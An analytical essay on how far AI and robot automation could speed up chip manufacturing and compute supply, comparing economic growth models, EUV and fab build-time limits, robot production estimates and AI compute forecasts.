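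The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot. If the factory's owner normally spreads its cost over ten years, but the number of robots has to double in one, each year's robots must cover ten times as much of that cost. Rushing the construction would also add to the cost. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and removing human mental work from the cost of a robot lowers it to about one year.

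Both methods therefore rely on a judgement about AI's effect to shorten the doubling time from roughly two years to one. Forethought gives a doubling time "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. A doubling time of two years has precedents in solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, but the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson also points out that the estimates assume people reinvest all output. If they kept reinvesting only a fifth, as they do today, growth would be five times slower.

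### A model of the whole supply chain

A robot factory needs steel, and a steelworks needs ore, power and machinery, so all of these industries have to grow together. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, accounts for this in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The US government's tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment those industries use. Binder gives the details in a series of posts called *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).

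To illustrate the calculation, suppose an economy has a single good that serves as both material and machine. A stock worth $100 produces $130 of the good a year, uses up $50 as material and needs $10 to replace what wears out. The remaining $70 becomes new stock, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year and doubles in about one year.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance has to hold for every good:

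x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A gives the materials used up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment an industry needs. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest growth rate, g, at which some mix of industries satisfies all the balances. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States now, and households consume nothing.

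Binder then adds the things that slow growth, one after another. These are the resulting doubling times in years:

| What the model includes | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock work with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| + cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| + more expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| + delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
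| + people consuming roughly half of output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Coarser tables for most other rich countries give results similar to America's, with doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years if labour is free. Switching from fossil fuels to nuclear power, or to solar panels with batteries, would lengthen the doubling time to about 1.5 years, even before counting construction delays.

In the fastest-growing mix, robots make up only 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Binder therefore writes that a tenfold increase in their cost would not slow growth significantly. In the technical version, however, a tenfold increase in both costs would lengthen the doubling time under round-the-clock work from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but the price of computing would affect its speed.

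Today's economy could not start growing at these rates straight away, because it makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses a simpler version of the model, with 71 industries, to find the fastest way to shift production towards machines while keeping consumption at its present level. On this route, machinery output doubles within months. Electricity output takes about four years to double, then another two to double again, because power stations need a lot of equipment and the economy already uses a lot of power. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

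All of this assumes AI that can do essentially any industrial job. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that, and the model does not predict when they will be. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), fairly comments that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. For chip supply, the model is mainly useful for showing that a shortage of ordinary materials and machines would not by itself keep growth near today's rate.

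### What build times do to growth

In the example with a single good, new capital starts work as soon as the economy makes it. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds a build time of τ (tau) years, which changes the growth rate to:

g = a × exp(−g × τ)

Here a is the new capital that each unit of capital makes in a year, or 0.7 in the example. The formula follows from the fact that capital entering service today comes from work done τ years ago, when the stock was exp(−g × τ) times its current size. Since g appears on both sides, it is simplest to solve by trial and error. With a = 0.7 and τ = 2, a guess of g = 0.35 works, because 0.7 × exp(−0.7) is about 0.35.

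| Build time (τ) | Doubling time with a = 0.7 | Doubling time with a = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 1.7 years |

More productive factories speed up growth much less when building takes a long time. Doubling a halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but shortens it by less than a third if the delay is three years. Halving the three-year delay while a stays at 0.7 would help almost as much as doubling a, bringing the doubling time down to 1.8 years.

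For a fab, τ should be lower than the three to five years it takes to reach full output, because the owner spreads the spending over time. If spending is even, the average delay between spending and full output is half the total. A fab that takes four years would then have a τ of about two years, and with a = 0.7, an economy made up entirely of such projects would double every two years.

Most industries can build faster than that. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. For the main results, Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, so delays add only a couple of months to the doubling times in the earlier table.

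### How quickly costs fall with experience

Robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them. Many products follow a learning curve, on which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

cost = starting cost × 0.5^(doublings ÷ k)

The number k is how many doublings it takes to halve the cost. Forethought found no trustworthy data for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates for other industries:

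| Industry | Doublings to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Mostly electrical goods | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |

The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at one doubling but does not publish the underlying data. The memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied needed about three. The figure for Moore's law, the long rise in the number of transistors on a chip, is only 0.2, but like the figure for the whole economy, it is based on research spending rather than the amount produced.

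These differences greatly affect the predicted price of a robot. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, so reaching a total of 10 million takes at least 6.6 doublings. After 6.6 doublings, a robot that costs $100,000 at the start would cost about $22,000 with k = 3, $63,000 with k = 10, and $1,000 with ARK's figure. A price of $1,000 is hard to believe for a machine with roughly the same kinds of parts as a car. Binder's assumption of $30,000 looks reasonable by comparison.

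Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. But the learning curve describes only cost, and the growth rate also depends on build times. With a build time of two years, halving the cost of all capital would double a but raise the growth rate by only 46%. For growth to accelerate as they describe, robots would also have to become much faster at building factories and getting them running.

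### How many robots the world could make

Before robots can build many robots, people have to make the early ones. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimate how quickly human engineers and factory workers could do this:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
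| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The rapid growth in humanoid robots is weak evidence about future growth. It started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since few of these machines can do much useful work yet.

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs, demand for them would jump. Denain and Rivière compare this to wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. A government at war can order car factories to make tanks, but robot makers would have no such power. On the other hand, robots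 that can replace workers might attract far more money than any of these products.

Building a new factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a Western car plant could take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly the area planned for Terafab in Texas.

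The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the small gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers, one type of precision reducer, each year. A simple humanoid needs six, so the entire supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries and most sensors are far more plentiful. Robots with very dexterous hands, which would be useful for maintaining chipmaking tools, could need three times as many reducers or more.

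Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips. Their makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and need no cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These figures exclude any help from the robots themselves.

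Even the low end, 1.5 million robots a year, would be plenty for building fabs. An American fab on a two-year schedule needs about 8,600 construction workers on average, so building 20 at once would take 172,000. A robot that works nearly all the time replaces about four full-time workers, so 43,000 robots could do the job, or about 3% of a year's production. The robots' abilities are therefore likely to matter more to chipmakers than their number.

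### Could a few slow steps hold everything up?

The most serious objection to Binder's result is that averages hide the steps that are hardest to expand. Binder has capital data for only about 70 broad industries and therefore uses the electronics average for chipmaking, although a fab needs far more equipment per dollar of sales than a company that assembles computers.

This error would hardly change the growth of the whole economy. If an industry with 1% of output needs ten times the average amount of capital, total capital needs rise by 9%, and a growth rate of 0.70 falls to about 0.64. However, a reader in an online discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that leading-edge chips would be the main bottleneck. Binder (djbinder) replied that chips make up only a small fraction of the capital required and that extra production could compensate for long lead times. Binder also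 admitted to not having investigated the question in detail, and said a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

A part can be hard to replace even if it makes up a small share of the cost. By Patel's figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the EUV machines for a gigawatt of AI chips cost just over 2% as much as the data centre and its chips, but chipmakers cannot do without them. The input-output model handles this correctly only if EUV production can grow in proportion to everything else.

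Binder later added delays for individual industries, including 90 days to process a wafer and extra time to get a new fab working. With realistic delays and round-the-clock work, the growth rate was 0.68, close to the 0.63 from the simpler version. Binder leaves out order backlogs, arguing that they reflect a queue rather than production time. That makes sense for an economy that has already adjusted to fast growth, but the queue for EUV machines is one of the main problems for chip supply over the next few years.

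Binder also argues that if AI could not do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last task by then. This argument is convincing for work that most people can learn quickly, but much weaker for EUV mirrors, because millions of former drivers and shop assistants could not step in for Zeiss's few specialists without years of training.

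If AI and robots could do the specialists' work, the remaining problem would be the time it takes to build fabs. Davidson addressed a similar objection about mines, which take about three years to build even if the number of robots could double every year. He proposed starting eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the previous one. The same approach could work for fabs, but for capacity to double every year with a three-year build time, the fabs under construction would need seven times the capacity of those already running. A large automated economy could spare the resources to do this for one small industry, though not for everything it builds.

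Today's toolmakers are nowhere near that scale. Chipmakers will have about 340 EUV machines at the end of 2026, and doubling that number in a year would take more than five times as many machines as ASML expects to ship in 2026. Robots would first have to build and test the equivalent of several more Zeisses and ASMLs. This would delay the early doublings by years, but once the new plants could produce more plants like themselves, the number of EUV machines could grow with the rest of the economy. Another reader in the discussion of Binder's model noted that production of chips on older processes would be much easier to expand quickly. These chips could run many of the robots, though they would need more power and more silicon.

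### Robots need chips too

The robots would add to the demand for AI processors. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second, following a 2020 estimate by Carlsmith whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. On that assumption, one H100 could run almost four robots working around the clock, and 10 million new robots would need about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the compute that chip companies added in 2025. If each robot needed ten times as much compute, the same robots would need about twice what was added in 2025, and robot makers would compete with AI companies for scarce wafers.

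A full industrial explosion would eventually end that competition, but it might not make compute grow faster than it does now. If wafer capacity doubled every year and compute per wafer kept rising by 25% a year, the compute added each year would be 2.5 times the amount added the year before (2 × 1.25), which matches the recent growth rate. Robot-built fabs could then replace AI's rising share of wafers as a source of growth, provided robots could also build the machines inside them.

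## Estimates of how far automation would speed up chip supply

John Coleman, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, estimates in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that leading-edge chip capacity might grow by 17 to 18% a year instead of 14% if AI could do all office work tomorrow, ten times as fast as people. This is far below the yearly doubling that some researchers expect from a fully automated economy, partly because the two forecasts cover different periods and assume different AI abilities.

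### An engineer's estimate

SEMI forecasts growth of 14% a year. Coleman expects AI to raise that rate by 20 to 30% for the next two to three years, to between 16.8 and 18.2%. The same increase would raise growth in chipmaking capacity of all kinds from 7% a year to between 8.4 and 9.1%. Coleman thinks the 20 to 30% estimate would hold even if capable humanoid robots arrived at the same time.

AI would help in several ways. It could plan fabs, trace defects and train technicians, and there would no longer be any shortage of engineers. Coleman gives four reasons why the gain would still be small:

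- **Chipmaking machines:** Customers wait 12 to 18 months for an EUV machine. Assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including the work in the customer's fab, and ASML's suppliers have limits of their own.
- **Yield:** Leading-edge fabs have usually needed one to two years of test wafers to reach a good yield, and AI would shorten only the analysis.
- **Waiting times:** Concrete has to harden, and some equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults appear.
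- **Construction:** Better planning would save three to six months per fab, but crews would still have to do the physical work in order.

Coleman thinks robots would add less than 1% to output, because leading-edge fabs already run without people except for maintenance and repair. A robot that fitted the wrong seal could cause enormous losses, so fabs would test robots for months before relying on them. Coleman accepts that technicians are scarce but thinks the industry can train them faster than it could build millions of robots.

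Coleman is 70 to 80% confident about which steps hold up production, much less confident about what AI will be able to do, and calls the 20 to 30% "ultimately a guess". Any of these developments would change Coleman's mind:

- AI predicts yield accurately without test wafers.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Concrete reaches full strength in hours instead of weeks.
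- A new way of printing chips replaces EUV, and companies can quickly build the machines for it.
- History turns out to contain cases where automation removed the need for trial and error in a complicated physical process.

The post gives ASML's output as 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is correct. At 65 a quarter, ASML would already make 260 a year, well above the level Coleman would count as a breakthrough.

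### How much difference it would make

If capacity grows by 18.2% a year instead of 14%, it multiplies by 1.65 over three years instead of 1.48. Chipmakers would then have 11% more capacity, a level they would otherwise reach about ten months later. At the lower end of Coleman's range, they would have 8% more capacity and be about seven months ahead.

These figures are roughly consistent with the savings in the list, although Coleman does not derive them from those savings. If every fab opened six months early, capacity after three years would be 1.58 times its starting level, or growth of 16.5% a year. Running existing tools better would add another 4% to capacity, bringing annual growth to about 18%. Higher yield would increase chip supply further, because SEMI's forecast counts wafers rather than working chips.

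The 14% baseline is the weaker part of Coleman's estimate, since it predates chipmakers' latest spending increases. ASML's plans imply about 25% more EUV machines in fabs each year until 2028. Even if only part of that increase turned into extra wafers, leading-edge capacity could grow faster without the AI Coleman imagines than Coleman expects it to grow with that AI.

Growth in capacity for a single process is a poor guide to growth in total chip supply, because a new process starts with very little capacity. Taipei Times (2026) reports that TSMC, which is ramping up 2-nanometre production at five fabs, expects its capacity for that process to grow 70% a year in 2027 and 2028. If the process made up a tenth of leading-edge capacity, 70% growth would add only 7% to the leading-edge total.

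ASML's plans also provide early evidence on one of Coleman's tests, an increase from 65 machines to 200. ASML is considering 110 machines for 2028, and reaching 110 would be a third of that increase, with little help from AI so far.

### Why other forecasts are so much faster

The researchers who expect an industrial explosion start from more capable machines and look further ahead:

| | Coleman | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
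|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do at the start | All office work at ten times human speed, perhaps with humanoid robots | Direct human workers, and later control robots as well as people control their bodies | Essentially all industrial work |
| Period | The next two to three years | After robots replace manual workers | After industry has shifted towards making machines |
| What stays fixed | AI's abilities and most physical processing times | Physical technology, at first | American production methods of 2017 |
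| Tightest limit | EUV machines, construction and test wafers | Time and cost of building robot factories | Equipment and buildings needed to make more of both |
| Growth | 17–18% a year | Doubling in about a year | Doubling in one to two years |

The estimates depend most on the period they cover. A fab takes three to five years from groundbreaking to full output, so hardly any fab that AI helped to start could add much within Coleman's two to three years. Binder also expects a slow start, with the economy's total production taking several years to double for the first time. If that took four years, growth would average 19% a year. That would be an enormous acceleration for the whole economy, but it is hardly more than Coleman expects for leading-edge chips.

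The early years could be difficult for chipmakers. Binder expects investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods at first. Fabs would then compete with robot factories for the same electricians. Chipmakers could probably outbid most rivals while AI chips are so profitable, but their costs would rise.

Coleman and Binder seem to disagree about the toolmakers. Coleman assumes that AI cannot quickly change the capacity of ASML and its suppliers, and thinks of robots mainly as replacements for a fab's technicians. In Binder's model, robots also work for the toolmakers, their suppliers and the builders of their factories, so all of these can expand together. For the next three years Coleman's view looks more realistic, because someone first has to make the robots and show that they can do such precise work. It becomes less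 convincing over ten years, which is long enough to build new optics workshops and staff them with robots.

Coleman also keeps AI's abilities constant. If AI can do all office work ten times as fast as people, it can do AI research too, and its successors a year later may be much more capable. They might invent better lithography or a way to predict yield, both of which are on Coleman's list. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar go furthest in this direction, imagining a last stage in which tiny machines copy themselves. They use animals to guess how fast such machines could multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Nothing about today's fabs could confirm or rule out such machines, so this scenario is of little use in forecasting chip supply for the next ten years.

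### Three cases over ten years

The table below illustrates how much these assumptions matter and is not a forecast. Year 0 is the end of the year in which AI becomes able to do all office work, and leading-edge wafer capacity at that point equals 1.

| Case | Growth in wafer capacity | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | EUV machines needed in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 14% a year | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 70 |
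| Slow | 18.2% a year | 1.7 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 100 |
| Middle | 20% a year for three years, then 30% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 11 | 180 |
| Fast | 25% a year for three years, 50% for two, then doubling every year | 2.0 | 4.4 | 141 | 330 |

The cases rest on these assumptions:

- **Slow:** Coleman's upper figure lasts for the whole ten years, although Coleman offers it only for the first two or three. Robots never contribute much.
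- **Middle:** For three years, capacity grows about as fast as the number of EUV machines in Patel's forecast, which rises from about 275 to 700 in five years. AI and robots then help ASML and its suppliers raise their output by 30% every year, as ASML plans to do in 2027, and other toolmakers keep up.
- **Fast:** Robots can do most manual jobs from the start, and companies make several million a year by year 3. Robots build new plants for the toolmakers in years 4 and 5. From year 6, chipmaking grows as fast as Binder's automated economy.

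The last column assumes that chipmakers start with 340 EUV machines, the number they should have at the end of 2026, and that output per machine stays the same. The slow case needs about as many machines as ASML may already be able to build in 2028. The fast case needs three times as many, so it should be possible to tell which case is happening from ASML's orders and its suppliers' construction a few years before wafer output shows the difference.

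After three years, the fast case has only 18% more capacity than the slow one. After ten years it has 26 times as much, but that difference depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. If capacity doubled every two years from year 6, rather than every year, the fast case would reach 25 instead of 141.

A 141-fold increase would also need far more than fabs, including electricity to run the chips. By Patel's method, 340 EUV machines could make enough AI chips each year to draw about 100 gigawatts, if they made nothing else. At the same power per wafer, 141 times as many chips would draw about 14,000 gigawatts, roughly four times the average output of all the world's power stations today. The fast case therefore makes sense only if the rest of the economy grows similarly or chips come to need much less power.

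Once AI chips use most leading-edge wafers, these growth rates directly affect how fast compute grows. If compute per wafer rises 25% a year, the amount of compute added each year would grow about 1.5-fold annually in the slow case and 1.6-fold annually in the later years of the middle case. Only the last phase of the fast case would match the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

### How AI forecasts treat chip supply

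Forecasts of AI progress often include an assumption about chips, but rarely that automation will speed up the fabs. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or helps produce more chips. The software loop has the shortest delays and the chip production loop has the longest. Chip design falls in between because each new design has to go through a fab but can be made with existing tools.

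Tom Davidson's 2023 model, one of the best known of this kind, estimates the speed of an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing some human work to surpassing people at all of it. The model combines spending on compute, chip performance per dollar and software efficiency, and lets AI speed up research on both chips and software. It represents chip supply through spending and prices rather than individual fabs. Astral Codex Ten (2023) summarises the result as AI taking about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%. A fab begun at the 20% point would at best be reaching full output as AI reached 100%.

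AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, includes a much more detailed forecast of chip supply. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected the world's AI compute to grow about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. The calculation works like this:

1. Packaging and HBM capacity double every year, but newer chips are harder to make, which costs a factor of 1.2. Chip production therefore grows about 1.65-fold a year.
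2. Each unit of chip area becomes 1.35 times as powerful every year.
3. Together these give 1.65 × 1.35 ≈ 2.2-fold growth a year.

Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same gains in chip efficiency, the compute added would grow 1.7-fold a year. If chip production grew 30% faster, the top of Coleman's range, this would rise only to 1.8-fold.

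In Dean's forecast, AI plays almost no role in making chips, even though the scenario is about superintelligence. The forecast includes no automation of fabs, and AI-designed chips raise the average chip's efficiency in 2027 by only 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. So far, the forecast has slightly underestimated supply. It projected 18 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million by then.

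Newer forecasts give more weight to EUV machines. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, expects AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. It expects growth to slow from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by the end of that period, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. These figures measure electric power, so compute grows faster as chips become more efficient. The AI Futures Project has also lowered its 2025 forecast for 2030, from 435 gigawatts to 300, according to EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier version of the Europe 2031 page.

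The project's forecasts for AI itself moved differently, first later and then earlier. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, 一色 reports that the project's December 2025 model included shortages of power and chips and predicted later dates than AI 2027 had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward the date at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons they list all concern how well AI writes code, not chips. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to happen in 2027.

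If that is right, the most important events would happen before any fab begun today could open. New fabs would still affect how many copies of the resulting AI could run and how quickly it could spread through the economy.

### Why slow fabs may not hold back software

Models like the AI Futures Project's use a quantity called effective compute, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, try to estimate for the point where AI can replace programmers. In its simplest form it is a product:

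effective compute = compute × software efficiency

Suppose AI already uses most of the wafers and compute grows only about 1.4-fold a year. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency at least once a year. With one doubling a year, effective compute would grow about 2.9-fold a year. Coleman's faster fabs would raise this to 3.0-fold. If AI researchers made software efficiency double every six months, effective compute would grow 5.7-fold a year even with no change in the fabs.

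Better chip design can also make up for slow construction. If AI doubled the compute from each wafer, the gain would equal more than five years of 14% annual capacity growth. The new designs would still need test wafers and enough memory, but no additional EUV machines. Coleman recognises these possibilities and does not rule out an AI takeoff in under a year driven by better software.

A leading company can also get more compute by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Dean expected the leading AI company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold while the world's grew 2.25-fold. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. Like AI's share of wafers,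 a company's share of compute cannot grow indefinitely. Dean forecast that the largest companies would each have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027. If one of them then increased its share 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 100% in four to five years.

### Research needs compute too

The strongest reason to think that chip supply would still matter is that AI researchers have to test their ideas on the same scarce chips they run on. In Dean's forecast for 2027, the leading company uses only 5 to 10% of its compute to run AI researchers, but 35% for their experiments and another 20% to generate training data.

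How much this slows research depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a company multiplies its research workforce by 100 by running more AI systems, while the compute for experiments stays the same. If research speed depends equally on both and one can partly substitute for the other, it might follow this formula:

research speed = √(researchers × compute for experiments)

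Research would then go ten times as fast. But if every advance needs a fixed amount of experimental compute and the company already uses all its compute, the extra researchers would add nothing. Software progress could then speed up only as fast as chip supply allowed, so fabs would matter a great deal.

Good researchers learn more from each experiment, can try many ideas on small models first, and can find mistakes before a large run begins. More efficient software also means that experiments need less computing power. But some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and only a large experiment can show this.

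Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that by early 2026 AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, which they later revised to about 75%. They also expected training compute to grow more slowly in future, which would slow AI progress before any speedup from automated research.

The chip industry's history gives another reason for caution. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that chipmakers have for decades used better computers to design and make better chips. The industry grew faster than the world economy, but its growth did not keep accelerating. In one of the essay's two scenarios, highly capable AI arrives but does little to speed up the other things AI research needs, such as equipment. The main weakness of the historical comparison, which the essay acknowledges,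 is that AI may be able to replace human labour to a degree that earlier computers could not.

Even if experiments do limit research, new fabs would take a long time to help. A company short of compute in 2027 could move chips from serving customers to research within days, or rent them from other owners within months. Faster fab construction would begin to matter when those sources ran out, which would be in the early 2030s on Dean's numbers.
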